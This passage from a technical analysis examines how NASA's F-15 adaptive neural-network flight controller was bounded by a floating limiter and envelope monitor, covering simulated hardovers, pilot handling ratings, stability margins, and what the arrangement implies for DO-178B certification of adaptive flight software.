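| Stabilator frozen at +2° | 230 | 700 | 60 | 60 |
| Stabilator frozen at +4° | 430 | 850 | 60 | 60 |
| Stabilator frozen at −2° | 230 | 525 | 60 | 60 |
| Stabilator frozen at −4° | 430 | 550 | 60 | 60 |
| Canard failures, first set | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Canard failures, second set | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |

(Larson and colleagues label the stabilator rows as failures of the right stabilator, although their list of failures on the cockpit menu has the left one.)

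Changing the drift rate had an advantage over widening the window. If a fault pushes the command hard against the edge, the angular rate it can add before reversion is at most

ΔT + ½RT²

where T is the persistence time. In pitch, T is only 0.10 seconds, so the second term is small. Raising the drift rate from 1 to 90 deg/s³ increases the total from 5.2 to just under 5.7 degrees per second. NASA could therefore give the pitch network much more authority over a few seconds and lose almost no protection against a sudden hardover. What it gave up was protection against a fault that developed gradually, since a false command could now climb at up to 90 deg/s³ without touching the window.

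The loss of protection was greater in roll. With the stabilator frozen at +4 degrees, the final drift rate of 850 deg/s³ would let the upper bound move from 200 to about 412 deg/s² during the 0.25 seconds before reversion. The fault could then add about 77 degrees per second of roll rate, compared with 50 at the setting used before the failure. A command growing at the drift rate would reach the outer range of 775 deg/s² in less than a second, so the window would give hardly any protection beyond the range limit. NASA could presumably accept this because rolling adds much less to the acceleration on the pilot and the wings than pitching does.

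For one set of canard failures, the pitch drift stayed at 1 deg/s³ even after the failure, so the network never had much more than 52 deg/s² available during a short manoeuvre. Larson and colleagues do not explain this choice. A possible reason is that, in their simulations, an unlimited hardover was more violent with a canard failure than with a stabilator frozen at trim.

The team tuned all these settings in the simulator at Dryden until they met the pilots' limits on acceleration and kept structural loads below 80% of design limit load. They set the drift rates separately for each axis and for each type and size of failure. The rates are uneven, such as 850 for +4 degrees but 550 for −4 degrees, and seem to come from trial and adjustment. The team did not derive them from a general formula, so there is little reason to expect them to work for failures or manoeuvres that it had not simulated.

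They also depended on information that a damaged aircraft might not have. The network could adapt without knowing what had failed, but the limiter had to switch to the right drift rate for the failure at the right moment. This was easy in the tests because the flight control computers simulated the failure themselves. After real damage, the aircraft would need a separate system to detect and classify the failure, and that system could be wrong.

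Without such a system, designers would have to choose one setting for all conditions. NASA's pre-failure setting would limit the network to about 52 deg/s² in pitch. If damage required a larger correction quickly, the limiter would cut the network off when the pilot needed it. A looser setting would leave an undamaged aircraft exposed to slow faults on every flight.

### The limit on the pilot's stick

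The limiter also restricted the pilot, who Larson and colleagues say must pull the stick back no faster than the limiter's drift rate. In the 2006 version, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes list the pitch command as an input to the pitch network, so a sharp pull on the stick could make the network's output jump too. If the output reached the edge of the window and stayed there for 0.10 seconds, the network would disengage even though it was working properly.

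The rule is approximate because a pilot moves the stick in inches per second, while the window drifts in degrees per second cubed. How far a given pull moves the network's command depends on the weights at that moment. Before a failure the weights should be small, so the command would probably stay inside the window even during a quick pull. A network that had learned a large correction would respond more strongly to the same pull, but by then the drift rate was usually higher too. In the canard failures that kept a pitch drift of 1 deg/s³, the drift rate did not rise to compensate, so a brisk pull would have been more likely to cause reversion.

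Larson and colleagues call the restriction a reasonable compromise because it still allowed normal manoeuvres such as wind-up turns, in which the pilot gradually tightens the turn. That judgement was fair for a research flight, where the pilot had practised each manoeuvre in the simulator and could avoid abrupt movements. The restriction would be harder to accept in service, because a pilot avoiding another aircraft or the ground cannot choose to pull gently. If the aircraft were also damaged, a hard pull could remove the network's help mid-manoeuvre.

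## How well did the limits work in simulation and in flight?

The pilots required that disengagement change the aircraft's acceleration by at most 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways. NASA simulated hardovers to check whether the limits met this requirement. None of the published flight papers reports a deliberate or accidental hardover in the air, so the evidence that the limits could stop one comes from the simulator. The flights showed how smoothly the aircraft reverted to the conventional control laws and how the network affected its handling.

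### Hardovers from level flight

The simulated pitch hardover described earlier reached about 10.5 g with only the envelope monitor to stop it. Larson and colleagues report a peak of about 2.3 g with the floating limiter. If the aircraft began in level flight, at 1 g, the change was about 1.3 g, which meets the pilots' requirement.

The monitor acted at 6 g in that run, although Larson and colleagues list its limit as 5 g. The difference matters little here, because the aircraft would still have reached 9.5 g if the monitor had acted at 5 g and the load had again risen by 4.5 g.

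In a simulated roll hardover, the envelope monitor never tripped because the lateral acceleration did not reach its limit. In the wider envelope this limit was 1 g, twice the change in lateral acceleration that the pilots would accept, so a roll hardover could violate their requirement without triggering reversion. Tighter acceleration limits would have caught more hardovers but also ruled out useful tests. For example, the narrower envelope allowed only 2.1 g, and the team wanted to fly turns at 3 g and 4 g.

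Larson and colleagues also simulated hardovers after a failure. In one failure, the flight control computers multiplied the canards' normal response to angle of attack by a "canard multiplier". A multiplier of 1 is normal, 0 holds the canards still, and a negative value moves them the wrong way. The other failure froze the left stabilator at trim. In both cases the aircraft was in level flight and the hardover came 15 seconds into the run.

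| Simulated failure | Floating limiter | Peak normal acceleration | Peak lateral acceleration | Vertical shear in forward fuselage, % of design limit load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canard multiplier −0.5 | Off | 11 g | 2.5 g | Over 200% |
| Canard multiplier −0.5 | On | About 2.5 g | Under 0.25 g | Well below 80% |
| Left stabilator frozen at trim | Off | 8.5 g | 1.75 g | Over 150% |
| Left stabilator frozen at trim | On | About 2.5 g | Under 0.25 g | Well below 80% |

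(The canard failure may have been milder than the table states. Larson and colleagues give the multiplier as −0.5, but the menu setting printed with their graphs corresponds to 0 in their own list.)

With the limiter on, both failures produced about the same peak, although the canard failure was much more violent with it off. This agrees with the limiter's settings, because by the formula in the previous section a pitch hardover could add between 5.2 and 5.7 degrees per second of pitch rate before reversion with either failure. As expected, the rise of 1.5 g, from 1 g to 2.5 g, was somewhat smaller than that section's rough estimate of 2.2 g.

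These results are good evidence that the limiter stops the fault it was designed to stop, but weaker evidence that it works in general, because the team had tuned its settings in the same simulator until they met the same requirements. Larson and colleagues also describe load tests only for hardovers, not for the small or slow false commands that the limiter would have let through.

### Hardovers during manoeuvres

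A hardover is more dangerous in a hard turn than in level flight, because the airframe is already carrying a large load. The team therefore simulated hardovers during the manoeuvres it used to clear the aircraft for flight. These were full rolls with the stick halfway over, wind-up turns to 4 g, and rolling reversals at 3 g, in which the pilot rolls from a turn in one direction to a turn in the other. The team used a structural model to calculate the loads throughout.

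The team repeated the manoeuvre with one hardover per run, half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. Bomben and colleagues measured the aircraft's short-period motion, with the stabilator frozen at trim, at 2.11 radians per second, or about 3 seconds per cycle. The half-second spacing seems reasonable because it would place hardovers at about six points in each cycle.

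If any part of the airframe exceeded 80% of design limit load in a simulation run, the team normally did not fly that test condition. But if further analysis suggested that the simulation's pre-programmed stick movements were partly responsible, the team repeated the runs with stick movements recorded from a pilot, and flew the condition if the loads stayed at or below 80%. This was sensible, because pre-programmed movements take no account of how the aircraft is responding and may put it in a state that no pilot would. However, recorded movements cannot respond to a hardover either, so these runs did not show how a pilot would have coped with one.

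Larson and colleagues publish detailed results only for the hardovers from level flight. For hardovers in turns and rolls, they report the 80% rule but not the peak loads or the number of conditions that failed on the first attempt and passed with recorded inputs.

### Nuisance reversions in the simulator

The limiter was also sometimes too strict in the same load runs. In a few cases it reverted the aircraft within a few time steps of engagement, or partway through a manoeuvre. This happened with the largest stabilator and canard failures, usually because the pitch command reached the edge of its window. Larson and colleagues describe the limiter in these cases as "too efficient".

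The team again dealt with the problem by replacing the script with recorded pilot inputs. A human pilot could compensate for the aircraft's reduced stability with the severe canard failures, and for its tendency toward pilot-induced oscillation with the largest stabilator failure. Presumably this left smaller errors for the network to correct, so its commands stayed inside the window. Larson and colleagues do not mention loosening the pitch settings as a fix.

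This was enough for a research flight with a practised pilot, but the network was meant to reduce the skill a pilot needs in a damaged aircraft. With the largest failures, the limiter left the network connected only if the pilot was already flying well, so a struggling pilot would have been more likely to lose its help.

### Reversions in flight

Before assessing the handling with each failure, the pilots deliberately switched off the network-assisted controller during 3 g wind-up turns, half-stick rolls and 3 g rolling reversals to test the effect. Bomben and colleagues call all the disturbances benign but give no figures. Larson and colleagues report a simulator test of the later network, Generation IIa, with no failure present. Disengaging the network during pitch changes, banked turns and 3 g wind-up turns produced no measurable change in normal acceleration and at most 0.08 g of lateral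 acceleration.

A deliberate disengagement is an easier test than a hardover because no false command has already set the aircraft rotating when the network's correction disappears. The flights therefore support the claim that the conventional control laws could take over smoothly from a healthy network, including in a moderately hard turn, but they do not test whether the limiter would have caught a bad command first. In formation tests, the pilots flew two aircraft widths from the other aircraft, wider than normal, to leave room for an unexpected disengagement.

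The only published statement about unplanned reversions in flight comes from Bomben and colleagues. They report that the floating limiter caused no nuisance reversions with normal piloting technique but disengaged the system in "a few instances" of aggressive flying, which fits its restriction on abrupt stick movements. They do not say how many reversions occurred or which manoeuvres or failures were involved. Calculating a rate would require the number of reversions and the time the network spent engaged. It is also unclear whether these were nuisance reversions, because the limiter could have been reacting to a healthy network's response to large stick movements or to a network that had begun to oscillate.

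### Handling with a frozen stabilator

A limiter that never interfered would be of little use if the network it protected did not help the pilot. In the 2006 flights, the two pilots tested the frozen stabilator in formation, first with the network off and then with it on. They gave a Cooper-Harper rating for precise tracking and a separate rating for pilot-induced oscillation, on which 1 means no tendency to oscillate. The second rating appears here in brackets:

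| Stabilator position | Pilot | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | A | 3 (3) | 3 (4, improving to 3) |
| Trim | B | 4 (4) | Pitch 4 (2), lateral 7 (4) |
| −2° from trim | A | 3 (2) | 2 (1) |
| −2° from trim | B | 3 (2) | Pitch 4 (2), lateral 7 (5) |
| −4° from trim | A | 3 (2) | 3 (2) |
| −4° from trim | B | 3 (2) | Pitch 4 (2), lateral 4 (2) |

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes conclude that the network brought no consistent improvement. With the failure at −2 degrees, pilot A found the aircraft more responsive in pitch with the network on and no longer felt the cross-coupling. Measurements support his account, showing that the network reduced the unwanted roll from a fore-and-aft stick movement by about 30%. But pilot B experienced a lateral pilot-induced oscillation with the same failure.

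Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation by putting the weights recorded in flight into a simpler mathematical model and changing them one at a time. The main cause was a weight in the pitch network that responded to roll commands. It reduced the unwanted pitching when the pilot moved the stick sideways but also distorted the roll response. A larger weight in the roll network could have corrected the distortion, but the network's dead zone prevented this. The roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even while the aircraft was oscillating, so the weight barely changed during the task.

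In a second task, the pilots kept a gun sight on an aircraft turning at 3 g, and the network again had mixed effects. With the stabilator frozen at trim, pilot A's rating for first getting the sight onto the target improved from 5 to 3, but his oscillation rating worsened from 2 to 3. With the stabilator at −2 degrees, pilot B's rating for precise tracking in pitch worsened from 2.5 to 6. Bomben and colleagues conclude that the network made the aircraft much more prone to pilot-induced oscillation in pitch. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes emphasise roll instead, probably because they analysed only the formation task.

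None of the flight papers reports that the floating limiter or the envelope monitor ended one of these oscillations. Neither was designed to assess handling, so the aircraft could handle worse than with the network switched off even when the limits worked as intended.

The ratings are too few to show how much the network helped or harmed. When pilot A first flew with the stabilator frozen at trim and the network off, he rated precise tracking 5. A fault in a flight control channel then ended the flight before he tried the network. On a later date he rated the same task 3, still without the network, so practice alone had improved his rating by two points. Both pilots had also worked up from small failures to large ones. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who would face the large failures without that practice.

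Burken and colleagues report that precise formation flying with the stabilator frozen at trim received an average rating of 4 without the 2006 network and 5 with it. They too say that a firm conclusion would need more ratings. They also report that the improved network, Generation IIa, performed significantly better in flight with stabilator failures than either the 2006 network or the controller with no network. This improvement came from redesigning the network, since a limiter can restrict a poor correction but cannot make it a good one.

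### Handling with a less stable aircraft

The network did better with the canard failures. At a multiplier of −0.5, both pilots rated precise formation flying 2 with the network on, compared with 3 and 4 with it off. But in the 3 g tracking task, Pilot B's rating for moving the sight sideways onto the target worsened from 5 to 6 with the network on.

Later flights tested more severe canard failures. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, measured how close the aircraft came to instability in pitch. The pilots moved the stick back and forth at increasing frequencies, and he used the recorded response to calculate two stability margins. The gain margin here is how far the controller's overall gain could fall before the aircraft became unstable. The phase margin is how much extra lag the control loop could tolerate, expressed as an angle.

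| Canard multiplier | Gain margin, network off | Gain margin, network on | Phase margin, network off | Phase margin, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.3 dB | 6.3 dB | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.0 | 3.1 dB | 6.5 dB | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 2.5 dB | 4.6 dB | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.5 | 1.7 dB | 5.0 dB | 17.4° | 46.3° |
| −1.75 | 0.6 dB | Not yet flown | 12.4° | Not yet flown |

At −1.5, the aircraft would have become unstable after losing about 18% of the gain with the network off, and about 44% with it on. This is the clearest published benefit of the 2006 network, and it comes from measurements rather than pilots' opinions. The pilots had not yet completed the formation and tracking tasks with these failures, so the measurements do not show how much easier the aircraft was to fly.

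The same flights exposed a problem that the floating limiter could not have detected early. Bosworth reports that the network's weights kept changing, especially with the larger failures, when ideally they would have settled after enough manoeuvring. When a pilot repeated the stick test at −1.5 without resetting the network, the weights changed further and the overall gain rose again. Too high a gain reduces the stability margin at high frequencies and can eventually set the airframe vibrating. The network did not measure its stability margins, so it would have started to respond only once oscillations appeared.

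A gain can rise without producing a large or persistent command until the aircraft starts to oscillate, so the limiter may have nothing to clip before then. In the repeated test, one weight stopped growing only when it reached its fixed limit. That limit was inside the network, and the redundant flight control computers did not enforce it. Bosworth mentions no reversions during these flights.

### How closely the simulator matched the aircraft

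The evidence on hardovers comes from simulation, so it depends on how well the simulator represented the aircraft. Larson and colleagues tested this by feeding it the stick, pedal and throttle movements recorded on a Generation IIa flight in which the left stabilator froze at trim. The simulated angle of attack, bank angle, angular rates and network commands matched the flight closely, except for the yaw command, which was very small. The comparison covers only one manoeuvre with a healthy network. A hardover rotates the aircraft much faster, and no flight data exist to check how well the simulator represents that motion.

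Other comparisons were less close, with errors in both directions. The canard failures were milder in flight than in the simulator, so the hardover results for that failure may have been pessimistic. With the stabilator frozen at trim, the short-period motion died away more slowly in flight than in the simulator. Bomben and colleagues give a damping ratio of 0.43 from flight and 0.50 to 0.72 from the simulator. Lower damping would allow more overshoot after a disturbance, but the flight measurement was the noisiest of the set.

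The team chose the 80% cutoff partly because the loads model was also uncertain. A frozen stabilator forces the other surfaces into unusual combinations, and Bomben and colleagues say industry standards for simulation models did not cover the resulting interactions between pitch and roll. For the 2006 flights, the team selected only manoeuvres whose worst predicted load was no more than 70% of design limit load. The measured loads mostly stayed below that figure, but a few on the ailerons reached 84%.

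Such an error was fairly safe on the ailerons because their structure was stronger than the actuators that moved them, so an excessive air load would push the surface back before breaking it. The stabilators lacked this protection. For the published hardovers from level flight, an error of 14 percentage points would probably not change the conclusion, because the limiter kept the fuselage loads well below 80% of design limit load. For a manoeuvre that barely passed at 80%, the same error would put the true load at 94%.

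## How much of the certification argument moved onto conventional software?

Engineers relied on the limiters and monitors for most of the argument that a faulty network could not break the F-15, but for very little of the argument that the network would help a pilot. That approach works for a healthy aircraft, which can fly without the network. If an aircraft were so badly damaged that only the network could keep it flying, engineers would still have to prove that the network itself worked, however good the monitor was.

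NASA cleared the F-15 only for research flights, so the civil rules did not apply to the project. They are still a useful measure of how much the arrangement achieved.

### Six claims in one safety argument

To put such a system into civil service, a developer would have to support at least six claims:

| Claim | What it rests on | What engineers must still know about the network |
|---|---|---|
| No network command can overload the airframe | Limiter, envelope monitor, loads model | Nothing, if they check every command the limiter can pass |
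| The monitors catch a bad command in time | Limiter, persistence counter, envelope monitor | Whether its errors come as jumps, slow drifts or oscillations |
| Pilot and airframe can tolerate the switch | Limiter and conventional control laws | How large a correction it may be supplying at that moment |
| The conventional control laws can then fly the aircraft | Conventional control laws | Nothing |
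| The network helps when the pilot needs it | The network | Whether it learns a useful correction, and how quickly |
| The limiter does not remove the network when the pilot needs it | Limiter settings and the network together | How large and how fast its useful commands have to be |

The claim about overloading the airframe moved almost entirely onto conventional software. Since the network can act only through three numbers, engineers can treat it as a source of arbitrary commands and work out the worst effect those commands could have after limiting, without a theory of how the network learns. They still have to search all the commands that the limiter lets through, because the worst may not be a hardover.

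The limiter would never clip a false pitch command of 50 deg/s². If nothing opposed it, that command would add 25 deg/s of pitch rate within half a second, compared with about 5.2 deg/s for a hardover before reversion. The real figure should be much smaller because the compensator would oppose the command and the envelope monitor might end it, but the argument then depends on both of them as well. The published load tests cover only hardovers, so NASA moved this claim onto conventional software without showing that it held for every command.

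Conventional software also catches the bad commands, but nobody can estimate how often it succeeds without knowing what kinds of errors the network makes. For example, a limiter that stops every hardover still protects the aircraft poorly if most of the network's errors are slow drifts.

How tolerable reversion is depends partly on how much correction the network was supplying. The outer range allowed pitch corrections of up to 300 deg/s². An aircraft with actual damage would still need that correction after reversion.

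None of the argument that the network is useful moved onto conventional software, because no limiter can make a network learn the right correction. Whether the limiter leaves a useful network connected depends on both components. Testing the limiter alone can show that it clips at the right value, but not that the corrections a damaged aircraft needs stay below that value. The simulated load runs in which the limiter disconnected the network too readily were failures of the combination.

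### What DO-178B allows for a monitored function

DO-178B, whose full title is RTCA's *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (1992), ties the rigour of software development to the severity of failure. Each piece of software gets a development assurance level, which the standard calls a software level:

| Level | Worst failure to which the software could contribute |
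|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: it prevents continued safe flight and landing |
| B | Hazardous: for example, a large reduction in safety margins, or serious injuries to a few occupants |
| C | Major: for example, a significant reduction in safety margins or increase in crew workload |
| D | Minor: the crew can easily cope |
| E | None |

Failure here includes malfunction and loss of function. A network that could command a hardover with no safeguard to stop it would belong at Level A, which requires the most evidence.

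Section 2.3.3, on safety monitoring, allows developers to lower a function "to the level associated with the loss of its related system function" if a monitor protects against its malfunction. They then have to consider what happens if the network stops producing output, but no longer what happens if it issues a dangerous command. RTCA sets three conditions, on the monitor's own level, its coverage of faults and its independence.

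The monitor must have the DO-178B level of the most severe failure it guards against. For a hardover that is Level A, so the most demanding work is still required, but for a much smaller program that does not learn. This is a gain because the floating limiter consists of two update formulas, a counter and a fixed range, and an engineer can state the correct output for any input in advance. But Larson and colleagues do not assign the limiter a DO-178B level.

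Coverage means that the monitor detects the faults it is meant to detect under all necessary conditions. The simulations support this for hardovers from level flight. The limiter was not designed to stop false commands within its window, so a developer could claim credit for it against hardovers but would need other protection against smaller errors.

Independence means that the failure causing the hazard must not also disable the monitor. The limiter ran on separate machines from the research computer, so a failure of that computer could not have stopped it. The limiter also checked only the command, so a faulty motion sensor could not have prevented it from detecting a hardover. The envelope monitor was more vulnerable to sensor faults because it relied on measurements of the aircraft's motion. If it shared a faulty sensor with the network, the same error could cause the bad command and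 make the aircraft appear to be within limits.

A smaller doubt concerns where the limiter's settings were stored. Larson and colleagues print them under variable names ending in "conf_file" and also use configuration files for the network's settings, but they do not say which computer held the limiter's file. This would matter to an assessor because a fault that corrupted both sets of values could release a bad command and widen the limiter's window at the same time.

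A monitor can lower the network's assurance level only as far as the level set for losing the network's function, so it gives less relief on a damaged aircraft that depends on the network. On a healthy F-15, losing the network has little effect on the pilot. If an assessor classified that loss as minor, the network could drop from Level A to Level D. But if an airliner has lost part of its tail and is controllable only with the network's help, losing the network would prevent continued safe flight and landing, so the network would stay at Level A.

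A developer could reply that the damaged airliner would have crashed anyway under conventional control laws, so disconnecting the network leaves it no worse off than the same aircraft without one. This argument is persuasive if the safety assessment doesn't rely on the network. It fails if the developer uses the network to justify, say, fewer redundant actuators.

### Why NASA still tested the network

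Larson and colleagues wrote a formal test plan for the Generation IIa software, although with the limiter in place the team could in principle have flown a network it had barely examined. The plan consisted of absolute requirements containing the word "shall". Each requirement had a written procedure with scripted simulator inputs and recorded outputs. The test conductor and a witness each judged whether the software had passed.

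The tests covered the network with and without simulated failures, the data buses, the configuration files, the paths through the program and the response to deliberately inserted faults. In one test, an engineering pilot checked in the simulator that the aircraft handled acceptably at unusually high and low dynamic pressures, with the network on and no failures. This requirement concerned the network's own behaviour, and the aircraft could have failed it without approaching a load limit.

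When a test failed, the team classified the discrepancy as a required fix, a minor limitation or a problem that a change of procedure could avoid. New configuration files fixed some discrepancies. Others would have needed a new version of the flight program, and the team left them in place because it judged them minor. This is reasonable on a research aircraft, where engineers can brief a few pilots on every known fault and the control room checks each engagement, but an airline could not depend on those precautions.

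NASA's earlier guidance also concentrated on the network. Mackall and colleagues asked engineers to verify the description of the learning algorithm, the rule for stopping training and any stability proof for the adapting algorithm. For a pre-trained network, engineers were to find the minimum, maximum and average error against known answers, and confirm that the weights had not changed when loaded into the aircraft. For an online-learning network, they were also to measure how long it took to adapt. The guide dates from June 2002, before the published work on the floating limiter, so its focus on the network does not show that NASA considered limiting inadequate. The Generation IIa tests are better evidence on that point, because the team ran them with the limiter available.

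This testing mainly supports the claim that the network helps. It may also make bad commands rarer, but it cannot cover everything the network might learn. Trying five values for each of the 23 weights in the 2006 networks would require 5²³, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁶, simulation runs for a single flight condition. At a thousand runs a second, that would take roughly 380,000 years.

### The hard topics, and two ways around them

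Jacklin drew up a list of 25 topics from DO-178B and marked the ones that he considered harder for adaptive software than for ordinary software. There were only six:

- the performance requirements
- the full set of software requirements, including those derived from others
- the verification plan
- the test cases and procedures
- the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, in which a developer sets out how it will comply
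- the life cycle data, or records of development.

He attributes the difficulty of the plan and the records partly to the other four topics and partly to the lack of established ways to design and test adaptive systems. These six topics are few but central, because a developer cannot write a convincing test for software without being able to say what it should do. The easier topics, such as source code and problem reports, do not make up for that.

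A limiter gives engineers requirements they can test. Checking whether the pitch command leaving the limiter ever jumps by more than its permitted amount is easier than checking whether a network has learned the correct weights. But this requirement applies only to the limiter, and the requirement that the network help after damage remains as hard to meet and test as before.

Jacklin did not mark the safety assessment as harder, though he noted that it would be more complex. A monitored design relies much more on this assessment. The developer has to list how the network, the monitor and the switch could fail, alone and in combination, and show that the response to each failure is acceptable.

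Jacklin sees only two options for a developer who cannot prove an adaptive controller reliable in every condition and failure. The developer can narrow the requirements, so that the controller has less to do and the tests become more specific, or add online tools that assess the controller as it runs. In a sense, the F-15 used both, because the limiter narrowed what the network could do and the monitors checked the result.

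He also suggests that if the pilot switches the adaptive software on, it might be certified as a pilot aid, at a lower safety category. His example is a Garmin autopilot in Cirrus light aircraft with a button that levels the wings. It could recover from 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch, and it was approved as part of the autopilot. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because the button recovers a working aircraft from an unusual attitude and its software does not have to learn how a damaged one flies.

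The online tools Jacklin describes include the Confidence Tool, which uses a statistical model of the learning system to calculate how reliable the network's output is. Another tool, for NASA's X-38 crew return vehicle, moved the elevators and rudders slightly at chosen frequencies and calculated the stability margins in flight. The results agreed well with simulation. A tool like this could have detected the rising gain in the F-15's pitch loop before oscillations began, which the floating limiter could not do.

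These tools measure more useful things than a command limiter does, but they are harder to trust as the final safeguard. If a developer relied on the Confidence Tool to lower the network's level, the tool would need the higher level, and its statistical model would face the same scrutiny. The floating limiter is cruder but easier to verify. A sensible design might use the complex tool for early warning and a simple one for the final cut-off.

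Comparing two different networks would be less promising. DO-178B describes dissimilar software, in which separate teams or methods produce two versions of a function, as additional protection. Jacklin points out that two adaptive controllers could disagree on the way to the same end state. A monitor that disconnected networks when they disagreed would then disconnect healthy ones.

### Bounds, fallbacks and transients in later studies

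Two later studies examined how civil certification might accommodate adaptive systems. One of them, *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), reviewed the approaches then available and was written by researchers at Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, and Smart Information Flow Technologies. It traces the underlying difficulty to the assumption that developers can completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation. A limiter partly satisfies this assumption, because engineers can specify beforehand which commands it will let through, though not which commands the network will produce.

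The other study, *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), is research that NASA's Langley Research Center and Honeywell carried out with FAA sponsorship, and it does not represent FAA policy. It discusses bounds and fallbacks separately for different uses of adaptation, and the case for them weakens as the adaptive part becomes more important.

When software only estimates a parameter to improve efficiency, engineers can set a safe range for the estimate. If the estimate leaves that range, a monitor substitutes a fixed value, such as the midpoint, and the engineers must show that the jump to that value is safe. But when a controller uses the estimate to calculate its own gains, even an error inside the range can reduce stability, and the jump can upset the aircraft.

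For direct adaptive control, in which the learning process changes the controller itself, Wilkinson and colleagues say that it may be infeasible to set bounds or define a baseline for reversion. The case for using the system may then depend completely on analysis done before it enters service. The F-15 network also learned by a direct method, but it only added a correction to a fixed controller, an arrangement that the study describes separately as adaptive augmentation. The correction is easy to cap, and the aircraft can revert to the fixed controller. If damage makes the conventional control laws inadequate, however, the problem applies in full because the aircraft no longer has a working baseline.

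The study recommends several runtime monitors for its example adaptive flight controller, to detect loss of stability or convergence, excessive use of computing resources, and any departure from the assumptions behind the stability proof. The requirements would also have to specify how the system recovers after each alarm. The F-15 monitors that Larson and colleagues describe checked the network's commands and the aircraft's motion, but not whether the network's weights were converging.

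Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest fading gradually from one controller to the other. A fade would smooth the removal of a healthy network's correction, but after a hardover it would keep part of the bad command in place for longer. A designer would therefore need a slow fade for a planned disengagement and an abrupt switch for a fault, and the monitor would have to trigger the right one.

Even with monitors, developers still need better verification methods. According to the study, they need a way to group the possible learned states into a manageable number of classes, so that one test can stand for many, and a way to measure how much of the range the tests have covered. Neither method was known in 2016. A developer needs these methods, or equivalents, to argue that the network will help after damage, but not to argue that a capped command will not overload the airframe.

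Wilkinson and colleagues considered DO-178B inadequate for adaptive systems because it relies too heavily on testing. They also examined DO-178C, which replaced it in December 2011 and has supplements on subjects such as formal methods, the use of mathematical proof to check software. They thought DO-178C promising if engineers first specified the safety properties of the whole system, including when adaptation may start, what range of learned values is allowed and what happens outside that range. They did not finish their comparison with the individual objectives of DO-178C, so their conclusion that the regulatory framework needs no major change is provisional.

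They also recommend a safety case, a structured argument that links claims about safety to evidence. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, supports the idea in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* (2009). He argues that standards work well in conservative fields, where they can incorporate lessons from earlier systems, but are likely to work less well in fields where innovation moves faster than experience. Learned flight control is such a field, and a safety case would at least reveal gaps, such as missing evidence that the limiter leaves the network connected after severe damage. Jacklin doubts that showing a developer followed every best practice proves a system safe, but he concedes that the same doubt applies to DO-178B.

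In his undated slides, *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby is much more pessimistic about switching on an adaptive controller after damage. He writes that an automatic switch is "impossible to certify in my view" and that pilots would never use a manual one. If he is right, Jacklin's idea of a pilot-activated aid would not help much in the emergencies for which NASA wanted the network.

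Rushby prefers to have an untrusted controller operate inside an envelope guarded by a certified controller, which takes over at the boundary. He says engineers "sort of" know how to certify such systems and analyse their reliability. For a damaged aircraft, though, the envelope would have to be removed, and the system would again have to determine when to remove it. The F-15 limiter had a milder version of this problem because it needed a signal to raise its drift rates.

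### How good would the monitor and the fallback have to be?

A simple formula shows how the work divides. Let r be the rate of bad commands per flight hour, counting only those that would cause a catastrophe if nothing intervened. The monitor misses a fraction m of them. It catches the remaining fraction, 1 − m, but the fallback then fails with probability f. The rate of catastrophes is therefore

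r(m + (1 − m)f)

Jacklin writes that certification often calls for failure rates below 10⁻⁹, either from one system or from several in combination. Taking this as a rate per flight hour, suppose the network issues a bad command once in 10,000 hours, so that r = 10⁻⁴. The term in brackets must then be no more than 10⁻⁵. These examples are purely illustrative, since nobody has published such rates for the F-15:

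| r, per hour | m | f | Catastrophes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ |

If the monitor misses one bad command in a thousand, the failure rate is a hundred times too high even with a perfect fallback. If the fallback also fails one time in a thousand, the network would have to improve 200-fold, from one bad command in 10,000 hours to one in two million.

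To be 95% confident that a monitor misses fewer than one bad command in 100,000, engineers would need about 300,000 independent trials without a miss. NASA ran 40 simulated hardovers for a 20-second manoeuvre. At that rate, 300,000 trials would take 7,500 such manoeuvres, which a computer could run. Choosing bad commands in the proportions a real network would produce is harder, because 300,000 hardovers would not test whether the monitor catches slow drifts.

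RTCA states that developing software to a given development assurance level does not imply any failure rate, and that a safety assessment cannot use the levels as it uses hardware failure rates. A developer therefore cannot fill in the formula's missing numbers by declaring, for example, that a Level A limiter is wrong once in a billion hours. The formula helps show which part of a design matters most, but it does not replace the evidence that DO-178B requires.

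The formula also leaves out nuisance reversions. If these occur n times per hour and the fallback fails with the same probability f, they add nf to the catastrophe rate. With one nuisance reversion every 100 hours, the fallback would have to fail less than once in ten million reversions. A stricter limiter may reduce m but increase n, so it does not always make the aircraft safer.

As f approaches 1, so does the term in brackets, whatever the value of m. An aircraft that the conventional control laws cannot fly will be lost after a bad command whether or not the monitor catches it. The rate of catastrophes is then r, and only a better network or a better fallback can reduce it.

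Multiplying separate estimates of r, m and f is safe only if the same events do not make all three worse. Damage probably does, because it gives the network more to correct, requires looser limits and weakens the fallback. Suppose an aircraft spends one flight hour in a million in a damaged state, in which the network issues a bad command every 10 hours and the fallback fails half the time. When the aircraft is undamaged, r is 10⁻⁴ and the fallback never fails. The monitor is perfect in both states.

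The true rate is 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ catastrophes per hour, which is 50 times the target. Averaged over all flying, r is still about 10⁻⁴ and f is 5 × 10⁻⁷, and multiplying these averages gives 5 × 10⁻¹¹, well below the target. This product is too low because the bad commands and the failures of the fallback occur in the same rare hours.

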